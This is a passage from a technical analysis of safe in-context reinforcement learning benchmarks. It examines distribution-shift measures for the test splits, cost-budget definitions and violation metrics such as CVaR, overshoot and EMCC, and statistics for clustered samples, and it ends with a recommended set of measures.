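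The distance that matters is the one at the benchmark's value of α, and the paper is ambiguous about it. The main text defines $d$ as the Euclidean distance, while the proof in the appendix uses its square. Both definitions give the same limit but very different values at α = 0.5. The following table gives the results of a direct calculation, none of which appear in the papers.

| Setting, with α = 0.5 | TV |
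|---|---|
| One placement, 9×9 grid, plain distance | 0.49 |
| One placement, 9×9 grid, squared distance | 0.999 |
| One placement, 13×13 grid, plain distance | 0.65 |
| 25 independent placements, 9×9 grid, plain distance | at least 0.99 |

With plain distance, someone who sees a single goal can guess the rule correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With squared distance, the guess would almost always be right, because 94 percent of test goals would lie in the four corners. The test would then be much narrower, since an agent could succeed by trying each corner in turn.

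The rule probably uses plain distance rather than squared distance. Kwon and colleagues restate it with Euclidean distance in their paper on shielding, and their paper on algorithm distillation also uses plain distance. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should still check which one the released code computes, because squaring the distance gives a very different test.

The last row of the table explains how the shift can be moderate for one goal and nearly total for a whole map. TV equals 1 minus the overlap $\sum_x \min(P(x), Q(x))$, and the overlap is at most $\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$, since the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. Under the placement rule, the two exponentials cancel in this product, so each of the 81 squares contributes the same amount:

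$$\sum_x \sqrt{P_{\text{train}}(x)\,P_{\text{test}}(x)} = \frac{81}{\sqrt{Z_- Z_+}} \approx \frac{81}{\sqrt{18.1 \times 538.6}} \approx 0.82.$$

For 25 independent placements, the sum is $0.82^{25} \approx 0.007$, so TV is at least 0.993. The hazards are not quite independent, because no two can occupy the same square, but anyone who sees a complete map can still tell almost with certainty whether it is a training map or a test map.

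The shift that a given α produces also depends on the size of the map. The same α = 0.5 gives a larger TV on the larger grid because the edge is further away. This assumes that the test on the larger grid uses the same α as the training, which the paper on algorithm distillation does not state. For the robot arena, that paper lowers α to 0.2. In a square arena 4 meters wide, with distances in meters, this would give a TV of only about 0.09 for one placement. A benchmark paper should therefore report the distance between its training and test distributions as well as α.

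### Distinguishable maps need not be hard

A test can have a TV of 1, the highest possible value, without being difficult. In the chessboard split, the training goals and test goals have no square in common, so their TV is 1. Moeini and colleagues present this split as too easy, yet by their own measure it is further from the training distribution than the split they propose, whose TV for one goal is 0.49. A test with a TV of 1 can even be easier than the training tasks, for example if its maps contain no hazards.

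TV has this weakness because it ignores how far goals move, so it counts a goal that moves to the next square the same as one that moves across the map. A better measure for this purpose is the earth mover's distance, the average distance goals have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the chessboard it is about 1 square. Under the placement rule it is at least 1.56 squares, because the average distance from the start rises by that much. This ranks the two splits as Moeini and colleagues intended, although the gap is modest.

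The difficulty of the test depends on the agent's habits as well as on geometry. The hazards also move outward, which makes an agent's first steps safer in the test than in training. If the generator places the 25 hazards one at a time on separate squares other than the start, a square next to the start is a hazard on about two thirds of the training maps but on only about 9 percent of the test maps. For corner squares, the share rises from about 11 percent to about 63 percent. An agent that has learned to expect less danger the further it walks will therefore be least careful near the edge, where the test maps are most dangerous.

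To measure directly how much the shift matters, an evaluator must run the agent on new maps drawn by the training rule and compare the scores with those on the test maps. The difference can come from poor generalization, from test maps that are harder for any agent because distant goals take longer to find, or from both. A second agent, trained on maps drawn by the test rule, can separate these effects. Both agents face the same test maps, so any gap between their scores comes from their training. Low scores from both mean the maps are hard, while a low score from only the first means it has failed to generalize.

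The benchmark moves goals and hazards outward together, so a low score may come from searching in the wrong places or from wrong expectations about danger. To distinguish these causes, a designer could add two sets of test maps, one that moves only the goals and one that moves only the hazards. High costs on the hazard-only set would point to a safety problem. A low return with low costs on the goal-only set would point to a weak but harmless search.

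### Held-out speed limits

The two running tasks use a different kind of split. Moeini and colleagues set each speed limit by multiplying a default limit by a factor between 0.5 and 1.0, in steps of 0.05, and reserve some of these factors for testing. They describe the resulting test tasks as unseen but in-distribution, and as more straightforward than OOD tasks. However, the captions of the main results describe the test tasks in all five environments as OOD.

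The later version of the benchmarks has a wider range of factors, but the test factors are even closer to the training factors. In their work on algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues train on 64 factors between 0.5 and 2.0 and test on 30 others. If the factors are spread at random, a test factor is on average about 0.012 from the nearest training factor, or about 0.04 meters per second for a default limit of 3 meters per second. Their rule-based teacher doesn't locate the limit that precisely in three trials, so for practical purposes the agent has already trained on every test limit.

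The running tasks still measure something useful, because even an agent that remembers all 64 training limits has to find out which of them applies now. The split can't distinguish an agent that would learn a limit unlike any in training from one that only matches the new task to the closest familiar one.

A designer can easily test real extrapolation here by choosing limits outside the training range. The direction matters for safety because an agent may exceed a limit below that range from the first second, whereas a limit above it makes a cautious agent run more slowly than it could and lose some reward. An agent that has never met a limit below half the default can safely start every training run at that speed, so it has no reason to learn a slower start. Testing it with limits at 0.3 or 0.4 times the default would show whether it depends on that starting speed being safe.

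### Held-out goals

On the larger grid, Kwon and colleagues apply the placement rule and also separate the training goals from the test goals. They train on 103 goals, each with three different hazard maps, and test on 32 other goals, each with a new hazard map. This removes the overlap in the original version, where the generator can place a goal on any square during training.

With so many training goals, however, the two groups can't be far apart. The training goals cover about three fifths of the grid's 169 squares. Even if Kwon and colleagues had chosen the 103 squares closest to the start, the furthest would be 5.8 squares away, almost as far as the nearest edge, which is 6 squares away. They drew the goals at random, and the training rule should put about 15 of them on the outermost ring. Many test goals therefore have a training goal right next to them, much as on the chessboard.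 Only some, mainly near the corners, are likely to be far from every training goal. The new hazard maps are probably the harder part of this test.

A designer who wants strict extrapolation could place all training goals within four squares of the start and all test goals at least six squares from it, so that no test goal is close to a training goal. This would make the training set less varied, which might make the agent worse at searching in general.

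The number of tasks on each side of the split also matters. An agent trained on very few maps may fail on any new map, including one drawn by the training rule, and an evaluator could mistake this for a failure under distribution shift. This mistake is possible in the original comparison. According to Kwon and colleagues, the agent that Moeini and colleagues trained by algorithm distillation learned from only 8 tasks per environment. The competing agent trained online and received a new map for every run of 50 episodes. Its advantage in the test may come partly from training on more maps. Scores on new maps drawn by the training rule would help settle this.

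A small set of test tasks makes the scores uncertain. With 32 tasks and a true success rate of one half, the measured rate can easily be off by 17 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues run each test task 15 times with different targets and budgets, which reduces the noise within a task, but 15 runs on one map don't show how an agent performs on other maps. They therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test tasks with replacement 10,000 times and checking which differences between agents persist. Since a program generates the grids with almost no effort, using several hundred test maps would be a simple improvement. The test in the paper on shielding uses 100 per environment.

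### Budgets within the training range

The cost budget can also be familiar or unfamiliar. In all three papers, the test budgets stay within the main agents' training range, where the papers state that range. On the small grid, Moeini and colleagues train with budgets from 1 to 15 and test with budgets from 1 to 10. In the arena, both ranges run from 10 to 50. In their work on algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues also draw the test budgets from the training range. The benchmarks therefore combine unfamiliar maps with familiar budgets, so good cost control in these tests does not imply that the agent would respect a budget of 0 on the grid or 5 in the arena.

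One experiment suggests that agents can perform worse and less safely under unfamiliar budgets. Kwon and colleagues trained some agents on histories in which the budget was always at its maximum, then tested them over the whole range of budgets. On the large grid, without any correction during the test, these agents' average return at the end of a run was 0.167 lower than that of agents trained with varied budgets, their average episode cost was about 0.8 higher, and they exceeded the budget in an additional 8.5 percent of episodes. The comparison does not isolate unfamiliar budgets as the cause, because the varied histories also cover more combinations of remaining reward and remaining budget. In the other environments, the effect on costs was mixed.

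### What else can change

The five benchmarks change only the positions of things and a speed limit between training and testing. The robot's dynamics stay the same. In practice, the dynamics may differ too, for instance because the floor is wet, a motor is worn or a patient responds unusually to a drug. Moeini and colleagues mention earlier work on shielding that deals with unfamiliar environments, but note that it adjusts the agent's behavior at runtime and does not have the agent learn from its interactions.

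On the dark grid, a designer could introduce new dynamics by making one move in ten slip sideways. An agent that repeats a memorized route of eight moves would then finish without a slip only 43 percent of the time. To stay safe, it would have to notice the slips in its record and keep some distance from known hazards, even if this makes the route longer. This test is informative only if slips are absent or rarer in training.

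*Disturbances* are outside changes that interfere with the agent, such as gusts of wind or faulty readings. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* reports that pretrained in-context agents often perform worse under disturbances during use. To counter this, it proposes adding adversarial variations of the training environments to the pretraining data. An agent that has practiced with strong wind may handle wind better, but wind is no longer unfamiliar to it. An evaluator who wants to test how the agent copes with unfamiliar disturbances therefore has to keep some kinds of disturbance out of training altogether.

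The *cost function* can also change, and this is the shift most specific to safety. Suppose stepping onto a hazard incurs a cost of 3 instead of 1. An agent with a budget of 5 can then hit only one hazard per episode without exceeding it. An agent that tracks its remaining budget will detect after the first hit that only 2 is left, but one that learned in training to treat a budget of 5 as five hazards will incur a total cost of 15. A designer could also add a new type of harm, such as a cost for moving too fast in an arena where only collisions had a cost before. The agent would have to infer from its record which behavior incurs the new cost, without assuming that every cost marks a dangerous place.

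Finally, the task may change *during a test run*. In the Safe ICRL benchmarks, the map stays fixed throughout a run, so old information stays correct. If a hazard moves, the agent's record becomes misleading, and a path that was safe 20 times may be dangerous the next time. *Context-aware Safe Reinforcement Learning For Non-stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2021) proposes a method that infers the current dynamics from recent experience so that the agent can adapt safely. For in-context agents, Kwon and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Run and Ding devoted to changing environments.

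A simple version of this test would replace the map after episode 25 without telling the agent. On the small grid, the agent that Moeini and colleagues trained would keep the first 25 episodes in its record until the end, even though they would be outdated. The evaluator could compare episodes 26 to 50 with a separate run that begins on the second map with an empty record. If the agent incurs higher costs with the old record than without it, its memory has made it less safe. The comparison would also show how many episodes the agent needs before it gives more weight to recent costs than to old ones.

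### Graded shifts

Existing benchmarks each test agents at a single degree of shift. Results at one degree can't show whether performance declines gradually or collapses as tasks become less familiar, and designers have no principled way to choose which degree to test. A better benchmark would test several degrees and report the results as a curve.

The placement rule makes this easy because its parameter α can take any value. Both rules can be written as one formula, with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha d}$, where α is −0.5 for the training maps and 0.5 for the current test maps. The next table shows a possible series for the small grid, again calculated directly with plain distance.

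| α in the test | Average distance of the goal | Goals on the outermost ring | TV from the training rule, one placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (as in training) | 2.6 | 18% | 0 |
| −0.25 | 3.0 | 28% | 0.14 |
| 0 (uniform) | 3.4 | 40% | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 51% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 (current test) | 4.1 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 78% | 0.63 |

The first row is essential because it shows how well the agent does on new maps of a familiar kind. For each row, the evaluator should report return and cost separately, alongside the scores of an agent trained on maps of the same kind. The speed limits, the probability of slipping and the cost of a hazard could each have its own series. Changing one at a time keeps the curves interpretable, but a few tests should combine several changes, because an agent may cope with each change alone and fail when they occur together.

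Kwon and colleagues' paper on shielding gives an example of what such curves can show. They changed the length of the test run, which is also a departure from training, and kept the maps the same. On the small grid, they compared an agent trained with a record of 300 steps, or about 10 episodes, with one trained on 1,500 steps. After 10 episodes the 300-step agent was ahead, with a return of 0.83 and a cost of 1.1 per episode, compared with 0.75 and 2.4 for the 1,500-step agent. After 50 episodes the 300-step agent's return had dropped to 0.53 and its cost had risen to 4.7, while the 1,500-step agent had reached 0.98 and 0.6. An evaluator who stopped at episode 10 would have recommended the wrong agent for longer use.

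In the arena, Kwon and colleagues ran their agents for 100 episodes, although the training record covered only about 20. The Point robot's return fell from 0.64 in episode 20 to 0.34 in episode 100, while its cost per episode rose from 1.7 to 11.5, which is more than the smallest budgets allow. The Car robot's return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50, but its cost also fell, from 1.4 to 0.2. At that point the Car had stopped being useful without becoming dangerous, though its cost rose to 2.3 by episode 100. Kwon and colleagues had limited the agents' input to the most recent 1,500 steps, so that it was never longer than in training. One possible reason for the decline is that the input no longer began with the first episodes, in which the agent had explored the map.

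A drop in return and a rise in cost have very different consequences for safety. When an agent faces a task it can't handle, it is best if the return falls while the cost is still within the budget, because the user then notices that the robot is useless before it becomes harmful. Plotting return against the degree of shift, with cost below it on the same horizontal axis, shows which fails first and how much warning the user would get.

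## Setting cost budgets and measuring violations

A cost budget can limit the average cost over many episodes, the cost of each episode, or the cost of the worst few. The evaluator has to decide which before checking for violations, because an agent can satisfy one limit and badly exceed another. The choice of measure matters just as much, because counting violations can reverse the ranking of two agents that averaging their costs would give.

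### What an average permits

Moeini and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within a budget $\delta$, so that $\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta$ for every episode $k$ of a test run. The expectation averages over the random choices of the agent and the environment on one task. Suppose an agent has a cost of 0 in 99 percent of its episodes and 900 in the other 1 percent. Its expected cost is 9, so it satisfies a budget of 10, although one episode in a hundred costs 90 times the budget. An agent with a cost of 11 in 90 percent of its episodes and 0 in the rest has an expected cost of 9.9, so it also satisfies the budget despite exceeding it in most episodes.

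In the paper on shielding, Kwon and colleagues average over the episodes as well:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta.$$

This is the same as one budget of Kδ for the whole run, which the agent may spend whenever it likes.

A budget can also discount later costs. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) requires $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le C$, where γ is below 1 and C is the limit. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the 75th step counts less than half as much as one at the first step. The Safe ICRL benchmarks weight all steps equally, so an agent gains nothing by postponing a collision.

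An expected cost is also hard to check. In complex environments, Ma and colleagues estimate it from a single episode. For the agent that occasionally has a cost of 900, that estimate would be either 0 or 900, never the expected cost of 9. Even a sample of 50 episodes on one task would include no episode with a cost of 900 61 percent of the time.

Published results usually also average costs over tasks, which the formulas do not do. An agent with a cost of 0 per episode on half of the maps and 18 on the other half has an overall mean of 9. This is within a budget of 10, but the agent exceeds that budget in every episode on the high-cost maps. If a user's building resembles those maps, the agent's low cost on the others does not help. The evaluator should therefore calculate the mean cost for each task first and report the number of tasks on which it exceeds the budget.

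Moeini and colleagues train their agent more strictly than their formula requires. In their pseudocode, training penalizes every episode whose actual cost exceeds the budget and adjusts the size of the penalty by comparing the highest episode cost with the budget. This discourages high-cost episodes even when the agent's average cost is low. A benchmark that checked only the average would not credit the agent for avoiding them.

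### Limits on probability, on the tail and on single steps

A designer who wants to rule out frequent violations can limit their probability:

$$\Pr(G_c(\tau_k) > \delta) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } k.$$

With ε = 0.05, the agent that exceeds its budget in nine out of ten episodes fails, but the agent with the occasional cost of 900 passes because a probability limit doesn't depend on how large a violation is. If each of 50 episodes independently has a 1 percent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one during the run is about 39 percent. A user who wants a whole run without violations has to limit the probability of any violation during the run, instead of the probability per episode.

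To limit severity, a designer can use the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. For the agent with the occasional cost of 900, the worst 5 percent of episodes are the 1 percent with a cost of 900 and 4 percent with zero cost, so their mean cost is 180.

Eckel and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or above a cutoff. In this example, the cutoff for the worst 5 percent is 0, so the formula would include every episode and return 9, the ordinary mean. Such ties are common when costs are whole numbers and many episodes have zero cost. The evaluator can avoid the problem by sorting the episodes by cost and averaging exactly the 5 percent with the highest costs.

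The next table applies these limits to four invented agents, each with a budget of 10 and 50 episodes per run.

| Cost per episode | Expected cost within budget in each episode | Average over the run within budget | At most a 5% chance of a violation in each episode | Mean of the worst 5% within budget in each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 with probability 99%, otherwise 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
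| 11 with probability 90%, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 100 in the first episode, then always 5 | No | Yes | No | No |

All four agents satisfy the limit on the average over the run. Only the steady agent satisfies the limit on the tail.

A designer can also limit the cost of each step. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up the amounts by which single steps exceed a limit $\bar{c}$:

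$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[c(S_t^k) - \bar{c}\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ stands for the larger of $x$ and 0. Cheap steps can't offset expensive ones in this sum. Take an episode of ten steps with a limit of 1 per step. If nine steps cost nothing and one costs 10, the average per step is exactly 1, but the step-wise violation is 9.

On the dark grid, every hazard costs 1, so with $\bar{c} = 0$ the sum equals the total cost and this measure adds nothing. It becomes useful with graded costs like those in CRAX, where one deep entry into a hazard region may be much worse than several shallow ones.

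Xiong and colleagues count a policy as acceptable only if its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is zero. The policy must therefore also avoid states that are harmless in themselves but leave no safe way out, such as a car being too close to an obstacle to brake in time. Because an agent without prior knowledge can't achieve zero violation from the start, their algorithm instead keeps the total violation roughly proportional to the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times as long then has only about ten times the violation, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total eventually almost stops growing.

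The dark grid has such a margin, so an evaluator can plot the cumulative cost of a test run and check whether the curve levels off. If it keeps rising in a straight line, the agent has stopped learning about danger or does not act on what it has learned.

### A budget that renews

Because the budget renews every episode, a test run of 50 episodes with a budget of 10 permits a total cost of 500. The agent could locate all 25 hazards in the small grid by stepping on each one once, which would incur only a twentieth of that cost. A renewed budget therefore limits how quickly the agent may do harm but sets no useful limit on the total.

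On the grid, the evaluator can separate necessary costs from avoidable ones by counting first steps onto each hazard separately from repeated ones. A first step gives the agent new information. A repeated step can be a worthwhile shortcut or the only way through a wall of hazards, but otherwise it suggests the agent has failed to use its record. If an agent's total cost over a run were 60, at least 35 of its steps onto hazards would be repeats. The same split would be harder to make in the arena, where the robot can touch one object at many points.

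A designer could also set one limit Δ for the whole run:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_c(\tau_k) \le \Delta.$$

The agent would need the remaining part of Δ as an input, but the agent that Moeini and colleagues trained never receives it, since its cost-to-go resets to δ at the start of each episode. A user could approximate a limit on the whole run by lowering δ over time. For example, a δ of 10 in the first three episodes and 1 in the other 47 permits a total cost of 77, compared with 500 if δ stayed at 10. The two papers that describe how they set δ within a run keep it constant, so they don't show whether agents would follow a falling budget.

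### Choosing and sweeping budgets

A budget affects behavior only if the agent would otherwise exceed it. To find a suitable range, a designer can run a careful explorer and an agent that ignores costs on the same tasks. Budgets far below the careful explorer's cost make exploration nearly impossible, and budgets above the other agent's cost have no effect. The most informative budgets lie between these two costs, but a few on either side help show where performance breaks down and where it stops improving.

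Moeini and colleagues *sweep* the budget, repeating the test with 100 values drawn uniformly from 1 to 10 on the grid, 10 to 50 in the arena, and 0 to 5 in the running tasks. When each cost is a whole number, many of these budgets are equivalent for counting violations. Budgets of 4.2 and 4.9 both permit exactly four steps onto a hazard, so the 100 budgets on the grid amount to nine different allowances. In the running tasks, if each step above the speed limit costs 1, a fifth of the budgets permit no speeding. An agent can comply with those budgets only by staying below every speed limit it might plausibly face.

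A budget sweep is easiest to read as two plots, return against budget and cost against budget, with a diagonal line on the second where cost equals budget. If an agent responds to its budget, its cost rises with the budget but stays under the diagonal, and its return rises until the budget no longer limits it. If an agent ignores its budget, both curves are flat, and it complies only by accident with budgets to the right of where its cost curve crosses the diagonal.

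Moeini and colleagues report the first pattern for their own agent. Its total return rose with the budget in all five environments, and its highest episode cost stayed close to the budget. The results of the agents that adapt by updating their parameters barely changed with the budget. In the shielding paper's later sweep, one of these agents had an average cost of about 6 in HalfCheetah at a budget of 1.

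The comparison with algorithm distillation is less clear, because that agent also receives a target for its return. Moeini and colleagues raised this target together with the budget, so any change in behavior could come from either input. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on algorithm distillation by drawing the return target and the budget independently for each test run. In the running tasks, the formula Moeini and colleagues use for the target never gives more than 1, while the paper on shielding uses targets of up to 200. Unless Moeini and colleagues rescaled the returns, they were asking the agent for almost no reward.

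Kwon and colleagues pool the results over all budgets, so their violation rate depends on the range of budgets tested. An agent that incurs a cost of 5 whatever its budget would violate 44 percent of budgets drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, but none drawn from 5 to 15.

A pooled rate also can't show whether an agent responds to its budget. In Ant, Kwon and colleagues draw budgets uniformly from 0 to 15. If an agent's cost doesn't depend on its budget and never exceeds 15, its violation rate is its mean cost divided by 15. Their standard agent, Safe AD, which they trained by algorithm distillation on the histories of their rule-based teacher, had a mean cost of 5.55. The formula gives 37.0 percent, and the measured rate was 35.6 percent. The pooled numbers are therefore no evidence that Safe AD responds to its budget in Ant, though they don't prove that it ignores it. Separate results for small,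 medium and large budgets would settle the question with no extra work.

### Averages, maxima and runs of costly steps

The *mean episode cost* is the simplest and most common measure. It is a good estimate of total harm if costs can be added up, like scratches on a robot that each take the same time to repair. However, comparing a pooled mean with the budget is misleading. In PointGoal, Safe AD exceeded the budget in 13.9 percent of episodes, by an average of about 30 in those episodes, even though its mean cost of 10.04 was about the same as the smallest budget in the sweep.

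Moeini and colleagues also plot the *maximum episode cost*, the highest cost of any episode in a run, averaged over tasks. Severe episodes are easier to see in this measure than in a mean, but it grows with the number of episodes in the run. The agent with a 1 percent chance per episode of incurring a cost of 900 has an expected maximum of about 356 over 50 episodes and about 164 over 20, although its behavior is the same. Maxima from the grid and the arena are therefore not comparable.

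Averaging maxima over tasks has a second problem. If the average maximum equals the budget, either every run peaked exactly at the budget or some runs exceeded it. Moeini and colleagues state that nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, and a count of violations would support this more directly than their plots do.

The *cost rate* is the total cost an agent incurs divided by the number of steps it takes. Safety Gym introduced it to measure harm during training, which the cost of the finished policy does not measure. In-context agents learn during the test run, so the natural equivalent is the total cost of that run divided by its number of steps.

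Measuring cost per step can give odd results when success ends the episode. An agent that searches for 30 steps and hits three hazards has a cost rate of 0.1. If it later reaches the goal in eight steps and hits one hazard, its cost rate rises to 0.125, even though it has become better and safer.

Mean episode cost has the reverse problem when failure ends the episode, because a shorter episode leaves less time to incur costs. Eckel and colleagues compared two algorithms on a hopping robot whose episodes end early if it falls. One had lower episode costs in the first third of training, but its episodes were also much shorter. Evaluators should report episode length next to either measure.

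None of these measures takes the order of the costs into account. Ten costly steps in a row may mean that a robot ignored a clear signal, while ten separate ones may mean that it touched the edge of a danger zone and withdrew each time. Eckel and colleagues therefore propose the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). Let $d_\tau$ be the longest unbroken run of costly steps in episode τ, and $l_\tau$ the length of the episode. For a batch $D$ of episodes,

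$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\right].$$

In the Circle2D environment, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11 at the hardest level. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, because WCSAC spent much longer unbroken stretches inside the cost region.

In this comparison, CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one. The highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value, which put CPO at a disadvantage. CPO still had the lower score, so the conclusion holds, but a closer result could have come from batch size alone. A benchmark should use the same number of episodes per batch for every agent.

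A policy can have a low EMCC and still exceed its cost limit. At three of the four levels of Circle2D, the TRPO-Lag algorithm had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had settled on a short route straight through the cost region. Its trained policy had an episode cost of about 9, against a limit of 5. Dividing by episode length can also mislead, since three costly steps in an 8-step episode give 0.375, while eight in a 50-step episode give 0.16. For the Safe ICRL benchmarks, the number of consecutive costly steps would be easier to interpret. In the running tasks, it would show how long a robot keeps speeding after its first cost, including the time it needs to slow down.

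### How often and by how much

The *violation rate* and the *excess cost* compare each episode with its own budget. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. The excess cost is the mean of $\max(0, G_c - \delta)$ over all episodes, including those that stay within budget and contribute zero. Kwon and colleagues give an identity that connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, G_c - \delta)] = \Pr(G_c > \delta)\;\mathbb{E}[G_c - \delta \mid G_c > \delta].$$

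The excess cost is thus the violation rate times the *mean overshoot*, the average amount by which a violating episode exceeds its budget. With a budget of 10, the agent that has a cost of 900 in 1% of episodes has an excess cost of 0.01 × 890 = 8.9. The agent that has a cost of 11 in 90% of episodes has an excess cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The second agent breaks its budget 90 times as often but has about a tenth of the excess cost.

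The same disagreement occurs in real results. Kwon and colleagues compared Safe AD with A-Lag, an agent of the same kind with a correction that makes it more cautious after an episode exceeds the budget. The table also includes results for the constrained decision transformer (CDT) on the large grid.

| Environment | Agent | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Mean overshoot | Excess cost |
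|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 0.356 | 6 | 2.17 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 0.184 | 12 | 2.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 0.123 | 20 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 0.158 | 13 | 1.99 |
| Large grid | Safe AD | 0.894 | 3.85 | 0.229 | 2.6 | 0.60 |
| Large grid | A-Lag | 0.832 | 3.45 | 0.180 | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| Large grid | CDT | 0.010 | 2.14 | 0.108 | 4.0 | 0.43 |

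In Ant, A-Lag broke its budget about half as often as Safe AD but exceeded it by twice as much when it did, so the two agents had almost the same excess cost. Which agent is safer depends on the kind of harm. If every violation triggers an expensive shutdown, A-Lag is clearly better. If damage is proportional to the overshoot, they are about equally safe. If damage grows faster than the overshoot, as it does when a fast collision is much worse than two slow ones, Safe AD may be safer.

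Kwon and colleagues also tested the same trained A-Lag network with its correction switched off. In Ant, the correction lowered the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23 and the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08, so tracking only violations would have made the correction look successful.

In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost than Safe AD but more violations. The interval that Kwon and colleagues calculated for the difference in mean cost includes zero. The result is better read as the two agents having about the same mean cost, with Safe AD exceeding its budget less often but by more.

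The overshoot depends on what an agent does after its budget runs out, and implementations differ in how they show the agent its remaining budget from then on. In the work on algorithm distillation, the remaining budget stops at zero, so the agent receives the same budget input whether it has exceeded its budget by 1 or by 20, and can tell the difference only from its record of costs. In Moeini and colleagues' pseudocode, the remaining budget becomes negative. This gives the agent more information, but a well-trained agent may rarely have seen large negative values in training. Evaluators could test both versions on the same network and compare the overshoots.

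### Cost and return together

CDT would have ranked first on the large grid in a table that listed only violations, although it almost never found the goal. Its violation score is also a doubtful measure of caution, because CDT had the largest mean overshoot.

Reporting return and cost in separate columns prevents this mistake but doesn't show how often an agent succeeds within budget. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 60 percent of episodes and breaks its budget in 30 percent. The share of episodes that are both successful and within budget could be anywhere from 30 percent, if every violation occurs in a successful episode, to 60 percent, if every violation occurs in a failed one. In the arena, where each episode either succeeds or fails, evaluators should report this joint rate. In the running tasks, they could report the share of episodes that stayed within budget and the mean return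 of those episodes.

The return and cost columns should also cover the same episodes. Kwon and colleagues measure final return over the last three episodes of a run but average costs over all episodes. This is reasonable for studying how good the agent becomes and how much harm it does on the way, but it can change the ranking. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag's final return was 11.8 higher than Safe AD's, but their returns over all episodes were nearly equal, at 242.6 and 242.5.

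Averages over a run also hide when the harm happened. A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost fell after the first episode in every environment, while Safe AD's violation rate in Ant fell in the second episode and then rose again. Reports should list first-episode results separately, because every deployment in a new environment starts with that episode and may end long before the twentieth.

### Clustered samples

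The test of PointGoal used 30 layouts. Kwon and colleagues gave each layout 15 test runs, repeated everything with three networks trained from different random seeds, and let every run last 20 episodes. This makes

$$30 \times 15 \times 3 \times 20 = 27{,}000$$

episodes, but still only 30 independent layouts. If one layout has a ring of hazards around the goal, all 900 episodes on it will be affected.

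Statisticians call this a clustered sample and estimate its *effective sample size* with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, $m$ is the number per layout, and ρ is the correlation between two episodes on the same layout. With ρ = 0, every episode counts fully. With ρ = 1, all episodes on a layout have the same result and the effective size is 30. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 gives

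$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{27{,}000}{1 + 899 \times 0.1} \approx 297.$$

For Safe AD's violation rate of 13.9 percent in PointGoal, 27,000 independent episodes would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. With an effective size of 297, the margin is about 3.9 points. Kwon and colleagues do not report ρ, so the value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but the formula shows how little the number of episodes matters. Their large-grid test has 72,000 episodes across 32 layouts, and with the same correlation its effective size is only about 319.

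Additional layouts help much more. Spreading the 27,000 episodes over 300 layouts, with 90 on each, would give an effective sample size of about 2,700 with the same computing time.

Clustering also affects the shaded bands in published plots. Kwon and colleagues calculate these bands from the spread over test runs, with 1,350 runs for each agent in PointGoal. If runs on the same layout have a correlation of 0.1, the bands should be about 2.3 times as wide. Their intervals from resampling whole test tasks don't have this problem. The standard errors in the paper on shielding, calculated over 100 test tasks, are also sound. A simple alternative is to compute one violation rate per layout and treat these rates as the data.

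Neither approach covers the variation between training seeds, which can be large. Kwon and colleagues compared Safe AD's violation rate in Ant after training on varied budgets and after training on a single fixed budget. Varied budgets raised the rate by 8.4 percentage points with one seed, lowered it by 13.5 points with another, and raised it by 30 points with the third. A reliable average would require training more networks, which takes far more compute than adding layouts. Running more test episodes on the same three networks would not be enough.

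Comparisons between agents are more precise when all agents face the same conditions. Kwon and colleagues use the same layouts, budgets and return targets for each method, so a difficult layout lowers every agent's score and its effect largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another. An evaluator should calculate the difference on each layout first, then the average difference and its interval.

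### A recommended set of measures

The following set fits the Safe ICRL benchmarks and needs only a log of rewards and costs at each step, labeled with the layout, seed and budget.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Return in each episode, and the share of episodes that succeed within budget |
| Total harm | Mean cost in each episode, with the first episode listed separately, and total cost over the run |
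| Violations | Violation rate and mean overshoot, with their product, the excess cost |
| Severe episodes | Mean cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes, and the highest cost with the number of episodes behind it |
| Persistence | Longest unbroken run of costly steps, and episode length |
| Response to the budget | Return, cost and violation rate as curves over the budget |
| Uncertainty | Number of layouts, intervals from resampling whole layouts, and separate results for each seed |

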